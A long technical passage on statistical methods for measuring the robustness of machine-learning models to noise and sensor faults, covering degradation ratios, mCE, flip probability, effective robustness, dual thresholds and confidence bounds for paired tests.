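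Newer benchmarks keep the method but choose a reference that suits the task. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tests 26 models that count people in photographs and scales their errors by those of CSRNet, one of the 26. The small model MCNN degrades less than the larger Gramformer, with a median relative increase in error of 23.6% against 30.2%. But its mCE is twice as high (1.62 against 0.81, with CSRNet at 1) because its counts are poor even on unperturbed photographs. *From Code to Field* (2025), on diagnosing disease in mango leaves, reports the opposite pattern. The network Xception has a lower mCE than the reference, ResNet-101, but a relative CE above 130 for several types of noise. That matters to anyone who expects noisy photographs, and they couldn't tell it from the mCE alone.

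The reference can also be the error of a naive predictor. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* divides the corrupted error by this naive error, which stays constant across models, faults and severities. Suppose a model estimates a temperature to within 0.5 °C on clean data and 1 °C with a faulty sensor, and the naive predictor's typical error is 2 °C. The degradation ratio is 2, but the model's error with the faulty sensor is still half the naive error. The model becomes no better than the naive predictor when the degradation ratio reaches the naive error divided by the clean error, which is 4 here. A developer setting a threshold on the degradation ratio should know this figure, because any higher threshold would allow errors larger than the naive predictor's.

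### Counting changed answers

The flip probability measures stability rather than error, so it needs no labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with small perturbations. For noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean photograph:

flip probability = noisy frames whose label differs from the clean one / all noisy frames

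For perturbations that build up gradually, such as tilt, they compare each frame with the one before it. Comparing every frame with the first can give a very different result. If a model switches from "stop" to "speed limit" halfway through a 31-frame sequence and stays there, comparing consecutive frames gives one flip in 30 comparisons, while comparing every frame with the first gives about 15.

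AlexNet's flip probability under Gaussian noise is 23.65%. ResNet-50's is about 14%, or 59% of AlexNet's. That 59% is ResNet-50's flip rate for Gaussian noise, and the average of its flip rates over the ten perturbations is its mean flip rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a relative version. A clean photograph compared with itself never produces a flip, so there is no clean value to subtract or divide by.

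The error counts for A and B limit their flip probabilities but don't determine the exact values. A's is between 3% and 7%. It is 3% if all 200 original mistakes keep the same wrong labels and noise adds 300 new mistakes, and 7% if noise corrects all 200 and causes 500 others. B's is between 4% and 24%. The lower limit is useful in practice because error can't rise by more than the share of labels that change. If noise changes the model's label on 1% of a team's million unlabelled photographs, the team knows that noise has added at most one percentage point of error on them, provided it left the correct answers unchanged.

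Flip probability can also rank models differently from error. ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but its predictions change more often, with a mean flip rate of 72.8 against 66.9.

### Averages, maxima and the order of division

A test with eight families at five severities produces 40 perturbed errors, which most reports reduce to one or two numbers. Averaging over families can hide a complete failure in one family, and averaging over severities can hide a complete failure at the highest severity. If a model's degradation ratio is 1.1 in seven families and 4 in the eighth, the mean is 1.46, so the model passes a threshold of 1.5.

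For this reason Windmann and colleagues average over severities but take the maximum over faults:

worst-scenario degradation = max over faults of (mean perturbed error / clean error)

Requiring the maximum to stay below a threshold is the same as applying that threshold to every family separately, so this rule suits an acceptance test. It also makes the choice of severities more important, because one family with an unreasonably strong top level can determine the result. Adding a family can raise the maximum but never lower it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same families.

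Windmann and colleagues report the clean error and the error under the worst fault alongside the ratio, which is useful because a model that is already inaccurate on clean data can have a low ratio. On the wind-turbine data, Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, has the second-lowest worst-scenario degradation of seven forecasters, but its clean error is higher than that of a method that simply repeats the last reading.

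Averages over families also hide differences between models. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks 11 driving models on clean images and under nine corruptions. The ranking changes little under noise or overexposure, but under snow 17 of the 55 pairs of models swap order. One model rises from seventh to second, and another falls from sixth to last. Someone choosing a model for snowy roads could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at the mean.

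Another trap is the order of averaging and dividing. With a single set of clean inputs, the order doesn't matter, because every perturbed error has the same denominator. It matters when the denominators differ, for instance between datasets. Suppose a classifier's error rises from 1% to 4% on motorway signs and from 10% to 12% on town signs, with equal numbers of photographs of each.

| | Clean error | Perturbed error | Ratio |
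|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway signs | 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| Town signs | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Mean of the two ratios | | | 2.6 |
| Ratio of the two means | 5.5% | 8% | 1.45 |

The classifier fails a threshold of 2 by the first method and passes by the second. The ratio of means weights each photograph equally and matches the total number of mistakes. The mean of ratios weights each dataset equally, and a dataset with a very small clean error can dominate it.

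*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 forecasting models on six datasets, averages the ratios of faulted to clean error so that datasets with large errors don't dominate. For DLinear, a simple linear model, this gives a ratio of 197. Dividing its average faulted error by its average clean error gives about 119. Both figures indicate a severe failure, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it would near a threshold. *TS-Fault* ranks the models by a median instead, to limit the influence of a few extreme results.

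The mCE and the relative mCE are also means of ratios, and the relative mCE is more fragile because its denominators can be small. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only about 17 points, but it raises the error of SqueezeNet, a small network, by about 40 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative CE of 229 for JPEG. SqueezeNet's relative mCE is 118, and it would be about 110 without JPEG.

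Software can make such averages harder to compare. OpenMMLab's *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, part of an open-source computer vision toolkit, stores AlexNet's 15 reference errors and averages the CEs of whichever families are in the results, so a tester who runs only three families still gets a number labelled "mCE". The stored errors apply only to ImageNet-C, so a team using its own photographs has to run the reference model on those photographs to get reference errors.

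### Fixing the failure and reporting the severity

An engineer can also start from the amount of failure the application can tolerate and report the strongest perturbation at which the model stays within that limit. Suppose the original noise is level 1 and the team tests A and B at two more noise levels.

| Accuracy at noise level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
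| B | 90% | 86% | 82% | 60% |

If the application requires 85% accuracy, and accuracy falls linearly between severity levels, A meets the requirement up to level 1.67 and B up to level 1.25. If the requirement is 80%, A meets it up to level 2.00 and B up to level 2.09. These limits are on the severity scale, so the team can compare them directly with the operating domain. For example, if the camera's noise at dusk reaches level 1.5 and the requirement is 85%, only A is accurate enough.

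Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, define a measure of this kind for worst-case changes. For each correctly classified image, verification software finds the critical size, the largest size up to which no possible change alters the label. The robustness margin is the size ε_σ below which a tolerated share σ of the critical sizes lies:

P(critical size < ε_σ) = σ

With σ = 0.05, up to five of 100 images are allowed to fail, so the margin is the sixth-smallest critical size. In a hypothetical example, the margin is 0.44 at σ = 0.05, and only 8% of images withstand all changes of size 2. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested the measure on three networks that classify handwritten digits.

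They argue that σ is easier to choose than a perturbation size, because engineers already work with tolerated failure rates. But somebody still has to decide whether a margin of 0.44 is enough for the intended use, which takes the same domain knowledge as choosing a perturbation size. Their suggested default of 0.05 comes from hypothesis testing and is unrelated to how much harm a failure does, though they say some tasks need a much lower value. The margin also leaves out images that the model gets wrong without perturbation, so a model with a high clean error can have an excellent margin. Anyone who uses the margin therefore has to report the clean error as well.

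McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, combine the range of severities that a model survives with its accuracy over that range. They choose a viability threshold τ, the lowest accuracy at which the model is still usable, and count any accuracy below it as zero. Expected Viable Performance (EVP) is the area under the resulting curve. With f(ε) for the accuracy at severity ε, or zero if that accuracy is below τ, the approximate formula is:

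EVP = Σᵢ ½ × [f(εᵢ) + f(εᵢ₋₁)] × (εᵢ − εᵢ₋₁)

For A with τ = 85%, the values of f are 0.98, 0.95, 0 and 0, and EVP is 0.965 + 0.475 = 1.44. B scores 1.31. With τ = 50%, A scores 2.24 and B 2.43, because B's slower decline at high noise now counts. McCoppin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real image classifiers. An ordinary network scored best when the threshold was above about 95% accuracy. As the threshold fell, the best scores went to networks trained to resist increasingly large attacks.

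Ignoring differences below τ makes sense for an acceptance decision. If a classifier is unusable at both 40% and 45% accuracy, the difference doesn't matter. But the sharp cut-off makes the score sensitive to the spacing of the severity levels. With τ = 85%, the exact areas up to the points where A and B cross the threshold are 1.57 and 1.09, so the coarse calculation considerably understates A's lead. McCoppin and colleagues recommend small steps, which require many more test runs.

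They also offer default thresholds for teams without a requirement of their own, based on how far a model's accuracy is above random guessing. The default is 25% accuracy for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. These values may help researchers compare models, but a road-sign classifier that is wrong three times out of four is not safe to use.

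## Why thresholds are set on relative degradation, and when the ratio misleads

A limit of "at most 25% more errors" allows 50 extra errors for a classifier that makes 200 on clean photographs, and 250 for one that makes 1,000. Relative limits have advantages over limits in percentage points, but they also let some bad models pass and make some good ones fail.

### The case for a relative limit

Some tasks are hard even when the input is unperturbed. Hasan and Peng's crowd-counting benchmark, CrowdCC, uses two sets of photographs, ShanghaiTech A and B, which show an average of 433 and 124 people per photograph. The median model miscounts clean photographs by about 63 people on A and 8 on B. An error of 70 people under noise would therefore be slightly above the clean error on A but about nine times the clean error on B. Dividing the error under noise by the clean error separates the effect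 of the noise from the difficulty of the photographs.

A ratio also has no units, so a team can apply the same limit to a model that predicts air pollution and a model that predicts the output of a wind turbine. It can also apply the same limit to tests of unequal difficulty. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) perturbs the images given to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and counts a severe failure whenever accuracy drops by more than 10% of its clean value. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that allows a drop of 8.8 percentage points on the easier of its two tests, where the model scores 88.4%, and about 3.2 points on the harder one, where it scores 31.5%.

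Dividing by clean accuracy puts models on a common scale, but the result still depends on clean accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, finds a roughly linear relationship between accuracy retention and absolute performance, with more accurate detectors generally retaining a larger share of their accuracy. The study's description of retention as "independent of absolute performance", and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets, is too strong.

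The last advantage of a relative threshold is that developers can set it before they have a trained model. Under ISO's draft, developers should set the threshold when they specify the system, when they may not yet know whether the clean error will be 1% or 10%. They can still write "at most 25% more errors". But that limit permits a perturbed error of 1.25% in the first case and 12.5% in the second, and nobody has decided whether 12.5% is acceptable.

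### When the clean error is very small

A classifier that makes 10 mistakes on 10,000 clean photographs and 30 on 10,000 noisy ones has a degradation ratio of 3, so 20 extra mistakes would make it fail almost any relative limit. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the clean photographs, the ratio is undefined.

In CrowdCC, the mean error of a counting network called CHF rises under perturbation from 57.2 to 74.8 people on ShanghaiTech A, an increase of 31%, and from 7.3 to 17.4 on ShanghaiTech B, an increase of 138%. The absolute increase is smaller on B (10 people against 18). Relative to the average crowd, the extra error is about 8% on B and 4% on A, so B is still worse, but by a factor of two rather than more than four. Crowd size is a safer denominator than clean error here because it doesn't depend on the model or training method.

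### When a model has little left to lose

A model that is already often wrong can't get much worse. If a perturbation removes all useful information, the model can only guess, and with k equally common classes a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Its degradation ratio at that point is:

ratio when guessing = (1 − 1/k) / clean error

The mango-leaf benchmark in *From Code to Field* has eight equally common classes, so the error from guessing is 87.5%. ResNet-101, with a clean error of 31.9%, then has a ratio of 2.7. A threshold of 3 could never reject it for being reduced to guesswork. For LCNN, a small network designed for mango leaves, with a clean error of 0.5%, the same collapse gives a ratio of 175. (A model can do worse than guessing if a perturbation pushes it systematically towards wrong answers, but a safety test shouldn't depend on that.)

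Subtracting the clean error instead of dividing by it can still make a poor model look robust, because a poor model has fewer percentage points to lose. Relative mCE is based on points lost, and ResNet-101 has the best score of the five networks in the benchmark, with 100 against 134.7 for LCNN. But LCNN's mCE is 48.9, so it made about half as many mistakes as ResNet-101, averaged over the 19 perturbation families. Anyone choosing a network to diagnose diseased leaves should prefer LCNN.

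A model's accuracy floor, the score it keeps with no useful information from the images, can also be well above chance. Saxena and colleagues measured this floor by removing the images and leaving only the questions. On MMMU-Pro, the harder test, each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%, but the models could answer some questions from the text alone.

| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
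|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Accuracy without images | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| Accuracy under the worst perturbation | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Severe failures in 133 conditions | 5 | 17 |

Under the 10% rule, the larger model looks much more fragile, but its worst result is still better than the smaller model's worst. The smaller model gains only 7.1 points from seeing the image, so few conditions can lower its score by more than 3.2 points.

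Saxena and colleagues offer a correction, which divides the drop in accuracy by what the model gains from the image:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images)

A score of 100% means the perturbation has removed all the benefit of having an image. Under their respective worst perturbations, the smaller model scores 104% and the larger one 85%, which seems a fairer description of the two. But the correction brings back the problem of small denominators. The 7.1 points are about 38 of the 532 questions in the sample, so a few lucky answers can shift the score noticeably.

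Accuracy retention can favour a weak model too. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the model ABMIL retained 96% of its clean performance under common corruptions, while ZACH-ViT retained 92%. ZACH-ViT still had the best average rank on the corrupted images, because ABMIL had a weaker clean baseline on most datasets.

### Passing by making the clean error worse

The road-sign classifier has a clean error of 2% and a perturbed error of 2.6%, a relative increase of 30%, so it fails a limit of 25%. Its developers could try to reduce the perturbed error, but they could also pass by releasing an older version with a clean error of 4% and a perturbed error of 4.8%. That version's relative increase is only 20%, although it makes twice as many mistakes in good light and almost twice as many in noise.

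This can happen without dishonesty. Training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy, and a developer who watches only the ratio may not notice by how much. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that papers on adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial perturbations, rarely show the accuracy of ordinary models for comparison. It attributes this to habit and practical problems rather than bad faith. Researchers compare their models with earlier robust models, and robust and ordinary models often differ in architecture or training data. *VanillaBench* supplies the missing comparisons, including one with ordinary models of the same architecture, which is the most useful for measuring how much the robust training itself reduced accuracy.

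### Seven forecasters under eight sensor faults

SensorFault-Bench shows how often these problems arise in practice. Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasters on four datasets with the eight faults described earlier:

- SeasonalNaive repeats the last reading, or the readings from the previous day on the transformer and freeway data.
- DLinear is a linear model.
- GRU is a recurrent network, which reads the measurements one after another.
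- ModernTCN is a convolutional network.
- TSMixer consists of simple fully connected layers.
- PatchTST is a transformer.
- Chronos-2 is the large pretrained model, used without further training.

Each cell below shows the mean squared error on clean input, the mean squared error under the model's worst fault, and their ratio in brackets.

| | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Freeway traffic |
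|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
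| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On the freeway data, SeasonalNaive has the second-lowest ratio, 1.21, and PatchTST the second-highest, 1.68. But PatchTST's error under its worst fault is 0.759, while SeasonalNaive's is 1.270 even with every sensor working. A team that chose between them by ratio would pick the forecaster with about twice the error under its worst fault. On the transformer data, GRU has the lowest ratio but also the highest clean error, and four other forecasters have lower errors under faults. The model with the lowest ratio also has the lowest error under its worst fault in only one of the four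 datasets, the wind turbine.

The ratio still contributes something that clean error can't. Chronos-2 has the third-lowest clean error on the freeway data, so a conventional comparison would make it look like a reasonable choice, and then a stuck sensor nearly doubles its error. An even better example comes from retraining. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the air-quality data three times with different random seeds. The clean errors were almost identical, between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst-case ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They then looked at 14 configurations from the bad run whose clean validation losses were within 3% of the best. Four of them, which shared a wide internal layer and a high learning rate, had an average ratio of 2.39 and were most sensitive to a single spike. The other ten averaged 1.33 and were most sensitive to noise. Developers therefore have to repeat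 the test whenever they retrain, even if the clean error hasn't moved. (This case was exceptional. For 18 of the 20 combinations of retrained model and dataset, the ratio varied by no more than 0.118 between runs.)

The most damaging fault depended on the task. It was usually noise on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, and usually a stuck sensor or missing data on the other two datasets. The prediction target seems to explain part of this difference. When Windmann and colleagues had the models predict only oil temperature on the transformer data, the worst fault changed from missing or stuck readings to distorted values for all seven forecasters.

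### Methods that improve one number and worsen another

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven ways of making the forecasters more robust, and none worked everywhere. Adversarial training and training with random noise lowered the worst-case ratio on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise was the main problem. Training on simulated faults helped most on the freeway data. Averaging several models was the most reliable way to reduce error, though its effect on the ratio was small and inconsistent.

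The freeway results include three changes for which the ratio alone would give a poor idea of what happened.

| Model and method | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST with an adaptive robust loss | 0.453 → 0.542 | 0.759 → 0.861 | 1.68 → 1.59 |
| TSMixer with adversarial training | 0.631 → 0.570 | 0.814 → 0.783 | 1.29 → 1.37 |
| TSMixer with RevIN | 0.631 → 0.530 | 0.814 → 0.868 | 1.29 → 1.64 |

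Training PatchTST with an adaptive robust loss, which changes how heavily large errors count, increased its error both with and without faults but improved its ratio of faulted to clean error. This happened in all three training runs. Adversarial training reduced both errors for TSMixer, but its ratio rose because the clean error fell by a larger proportion.

RevIN (reversible instance normalization) rescales each sensor's readings by their own mean and standard deviation over the input window, then reverses the rescaling in the forecast. On average across the four models that used it, RevIN lowered the clean error by 0.045 on the transformer data and 0.063 on the freeway data, but raised the worst-case ratio by 0.124 and 0.267. The lower clean error, which is the ratio's denominator, explains only part of that rise, because the error under the worst fault also increased, by 0.010 and 0.071.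 Windmann and colleagues suggest that a stuck sensor distorts the mean and standard deviation, so the model restores its forecast to the wrong level, but they haven't isolated this cause.

However, RevIN reduced the average error across all eight faults by 0.026 and 0.011. A team that expects a mixture of brief faults might reasonably use it on these data, but one worried about stuck sensors should avoid it. The increase in the ratio doesn't distinguish these situations.

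### Numerical precision in crowd counting

Developers often store a model's numbers in fewer bits so it can run on a small device near the camera. This changes the clean error, which is the denominator of the ratio. CrowdCC tests each of its 26 models on four datasets with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, under 23 corruptions at three severities. It always measures the relative increase in error against the clean error at the same precision.

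Going from 32 to 16 bits changed the relative increase in error by a median of only 0.04 percentage points. Going to 8 bits changed it by a median of 1.91 points, lowering it in 60 of the 104 combinations of model and dataset and raising it in 44. The published errors of two small networks, ZIP-Nano and ZIP-Pico, show why a lower or higher relative increase doesn't by itself mean that a network is more or less robust.

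| | Clean error (people) | Mean perturbed error (people) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP-Nano on ShanghaiTech A, 32-bit | 70.5 | 86.1 | 22% |
| ZIP-Nano on ShanghaiTech A, 8-bit | 62.3 | 82.9 | 33% |
| ZIP-Pico on JHU-Crowd++, 32-bit | 76.0 | 85.0 | 12% |
| ZIP-Pico on JHU-Crowd++, 8-bit | 91.4 | 95.8 | 5% |

The 8-bit ZIP-Nano counts more accurately than the 32-bit version on both clean and perturbed photographs, but it fails a 25% limit on the relative increase in error that the 32-bit version passes. The 8-bit ZIP-Pico counts less accurately than its 32-bit version on both, but its relative increase is less than half as large. Nobody was trying to lower Pico's relative increase to pass a test; it fell because compression harmed clean performance proportionally more than perturbed performance.

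A fixed reference avoids this problem because the tested model can't change the denominator. On JHU-Crowd++, the reference model CSRNet has a mean perturbed error of 86.2 people at 32 bits and 85.8 at 8 bits. ZIP-Pico's error is slightly lower than CSRNet's at 32 bits and about 12% higher at 8 bits, so the comparison correctly identifies the 8-bit version as worse. Hasan and Peng report the clean error, the perturbed error and the relative increase together. CCST has the lowest median relative increase, at 12.2%, and MobileCount has the highest, at 30.4%, but neither has the lowest perturbed error on any dataset.

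### Effective robustness

If models with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on perturbed inputs, a researcher may want to know whether a model does better on those inputs than its clean accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced *effective robustness* for this purpose. It compares accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a harder one, which may contain new photographs or perturbed copies of the old ones.

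Their example has one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The other model is slightly more accurate on the harder set, but it began ten points ahead and lost 14 of its own. To judge what a model should be expected to lose, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary image classifiers, plotted their accuracies on the two test sets and fitted a line. They used the logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. With x for accuracy on the standard set:

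logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

logit(expected accuracy on the harder set) = w × logit(x) + b

effective robustness = actual accuracy on the harder set − expected accuracy

The fit determines w and b. If it gave w = 1 and b = −0.8, the line would predict 64% for the model that starts at 80% and 80% for the one that starts at 90%. Effective robustness would be about +11 percentage points for the first model and −4 for the second.

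Effective robustness fixes much of what is wrong with a simple ratio. A model gets no credit for losing little accuracy if every model that performs about as well on clean data also loses little. Making a model worse in the ordinary way only moves it along the trend line, which doesn't improve its score. Windmann and colleagues adapted the method to forecasting errors. On the freeway data, SeasonalNaive ranked second-best by worst-case ratio but second-worst by effective robustness.

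It doesn't guarantee a useful model, though. On a test of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Those based on ResNet-50 were nevertheless 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary network, on average. They did well for their clean accuracy, but their clean accuracy had dropped too far. Taori and colleagues therefore also require an improvement over the original model, which they call relative robustness. (The name is confusing, because theirs is a difference in percentage points, while *Robust Onion* uses it for accuracy retention.)

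The result also depends on which models define the line and which clean test set represents normal performance. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on captioned pictures from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the clean test didn't match its training data, because its clean accuracy was then low and the line predicted low accuracy under the shift.

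Shi and colleagues solved this by predicting accuracy from both clean tests together, fitting a plane instead of a line. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned pictures, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero, which is good evidence that the apparent advantage came from the choice of test set. But the method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which companies often keep secret.

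Sometimes there isn't a line to fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested the relationship on about 3,000 trained models and found a strong correlation on many datasets, but Shi and colleagues note exceptions, including some image corruptions, which are what a perturbation test uses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases where models with better standard performance do worse on the harder set, including on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Windmann and colleagues had only seven forecasters per dataset and consider their fits fragile.

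A more basic problem for an acceptance test is that a model's score can change when other models are added to the fit, even if the model itself stays the same. PatchTST had the lowest average error under faults on the freeway data, but its effective robustness was negative because the fitted line predicted an even lower error. Researchers studying what makes models robust can learn from that result, but it matters little to an operator who needs accurate forecasts while a sensor is broken.

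### Limiting the ratio and the perturbed error together

The practical remedy is to set two limits and require the model to meet both. With E and E′ for the clean and perturbed error as before, r for the largest acceptable ratio and c for the largest acceptable perturbed error:

E′ / E ≤ r and E′ ≤ c

The largest perturbed error that can pass is the smaller of rE and c, so the ratio is the stricter limit when the clean error is below c/r, and the cap is stricter above that. If the road-sign team chooses r = 1.25 and c = 3%, the cap becomes the stricter limit once the clean error exceeds 2.4%. The original classifier, with a clean error of 2% and a perturbed error of 2.6%, meets the cap but fails the ratio limit. The older version, at 4% and 4.8%, meets the ratio limit but fails the cap, so the team can no longer pass the test by releasing it.

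Applied to the freeway forecasters, with limits of 1.3 and 0.85 chosen only for illustration, the rule gives these results:

| Forecaster | Ratio at most 1.3 | Error at most 0.85 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 1.21, pass | 1.537, fail | Fail |
| GRU | 1.28, pass | 0.932, fail | Fail |
| PatchTST | 1.68, fail | 0.759, pass | Fail |
| Chronos-2 | 1.91, fail | 1.150, fail | Fail |
| DLinear | 1.18, pass | 0.806, pass | Pass |
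| TSMixer | 1.29, pass | 0.814, pass | Pass |
| ModernTCN | 1.27, pass | 0.728, pass | Pass |

Rejecting SeasonalNaive is clearly right, but rejecting PatchTST is debatable because its error under faults is lower than that of two forecasters that pass. If the cap is based on the error the application can tolerate, PatchTST is accurate enough under every fault tested. But its error rises by two-thirds when a fault occurs, and these figures average over mild and severe faults, so a persistently severe fault could well push its error above the cap. A developer might prefer to investigate a model that fails only on the ratio rather than reject it. That is defensible if the developer writes down the rule, and what the investigation must show, before running the test.

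Two weaknesses remain. A road-sign classifier with a clean error of 2.3% and a perturbed error of 2.8% meets both limits, although it is worse than the rejected original on both counts. A separate cap on clean error, here perhaps 2%, would prevent this. The ratio also remains too strict for extremely accurate models, such as the one that went from 10 mistakes to 30. The team can exempt increases below some small amount d, so that a model passes if:

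E′ ≤ c and (E′ / E ≤ r or E′ − E ≤ d)

If d is 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 extra mistakes in 10,000, then 20 extra mistakes are acceptable whatever the ratio. The original road-sign classifier still fails because it makes 60 extra mistakes.

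## Deciding from a finite test set whether the threshold is met

The road-sign classifier made 200 mistakes on 10,000 clean photographs and 260 on the noisy versions, a degradation ratio of 1.30. That is below a threshold of 1.4, but the team wants to limit the ratio over all the photographs the classifier will process in use, and another 10,000 photographs would give a somewhat different ratio.

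If the rule is that the estimated ratio must be below 1.4, a classifier whose true ratio is exactly 1.4 passes about half the time. Worse classifiers can also pass, especially in small tests. For example, a classifier with a clean error of 2%, a perturbed error of 3% and 1.6% of photographs wrong both times has a true ratio of 1.5, but it has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring below 1.4 on 1,000 photographs and a one-in-ten chance on 10,000. The developer of a bad model therefore has a better chance of passing with a smaller test. ISO's draft has this loophole because its pass rule uses the measured drop without a confidence bound.

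A model should pass only if an upper confidence bound on its error ratio is below the threshold. A one-sided 95% upper bound is calculated by a method that, if the test were repeated many times, would give a number at or above the true ratio 95% of the time. With a threshold of 1.4, a model whose true ratio is 1.4 or more therefore has at most about a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. Small tests produce high bounds, so this rule gives developers a reason to test more.

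Medical researchers reason the same way when they test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by less than a set margin. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* uses the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, which the data have to refute. For the road-sign classifier, the null hypothesis is that the ratio is 1.4 or higher.

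### The interval for a paired test

In a paired test, the tester runs the classifier on clean and perturbed versions of each photograph, so each photograph falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the classifier gets each version right or wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 160 photographs wrong both times.

| | Noisy version right | Noisy version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 9,700 | 100 | 9,800 |
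| Clean version wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 9,740 | 260 | 10,000 |

Let p0 be the clean error (2%), p1 the perturbed error (2.6%) and p11 the share of photographs the model gets wrong both clean and perturbed (1.6%). Estimates of a ratio spread further above the true value than below it, so statisticians work with the ratio's logarithm, whose estimates spread more symmetrically.

1. An error rate p measured on n photographs has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its logarithm has a variance of about (1/n)(1/p − 1).
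2. The two measured rates tend to rise and fall together, because some photographs are hard in both versions. Their covariance is (p11 − p0·p1)/n, and the covariance of their logarithms is about (1/n)(p11/(p0·p1) − 1).
3. The log ratio is ln p1 − ln p0. Its variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the ones cancel:

Var(ln ratio) ≈ (1/n)(1/p1 + 1/p0 − 2·p11/(p0·p1))

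With the classifier's figures, this is (38.5 + 50 − 61.5)/10,000, or about 0.0027. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide to the statistics software, gives an equivalent formula in counts that is easier to use. The variance is the number of photographs on which the classifier's answer changed between right and wrong, divided by the product of the two error counts, which here is 140 / (200 × 260).

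The square root of the variance is the standard error, 0.0519. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its true value 5% of the time, so the bound is:

upper bound = 1.30 × e^(1.645 × 0.0519) ≈ 1.42

The test therefore doesn't show that the classifier meets a threshold of 1.4 or, since the corresponding lower bound is 1.19, that it exceeds it. An inconclusive result like this shouldn't count as a pass. The lower bound is above 1, though, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 60 extra mistakes.

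Each additional limit needs its own bound. If the team also caps the perturbed error at 3%, the classifier meets that cap because the upper bound on the error is 2.86%. The estimated absolute increase in error is 0.6 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 0.79.

### How many test inputs

The next table keeps the error rates the same and changes only the design of the test.

| Photographs | Upper bound on the ratio |
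|---|---|
| 1,000, each clean and noisy | 1.70 |
| 10,000, each clean and noisy | 1.42 |
| 30,000, each clean and noisy | 1.37 |
| 10,000 clean and a different 10,000 noisy | 1.51 |

Separate samples give a less precise estimate of the increase in error because one may happen to contain harder photographs. Their errors are independent, so p11 equals p0·p1 and almost nothing in the formula offsets the first two terms.

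A team can use the same formula to plan the test. Write V for the bracket in the variance formula, here 26.9. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of photographs should be about:

n = V × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln(threshold / true ratio))²

If the true ratio is 1.3, this comes to about 30,000 photographs for a threshold of 1.4 and 8,000 for a threshold of 1.5. The team should fix the number beforehand. If it adds photographs after an undecided result and tests again in the same way, a bad model gets a second chance to pass. (Statisticians have sequential designs that allow for repeated looks at the data, but the team has to choose one before it starts.)

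A published result should include all four counts. A reader who has only the error rates, say 2% and 2.6% on 10,000 photographs, can narrow the bound only to between 1.37 and 1.52, because it depends on how many photographs the model got wrong both times. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, describe the same problem in medicine. They examined 20 studies labelled as matched case-control studies and found that only nine reported a correct interval. Some of the others used methods for unpaired data.

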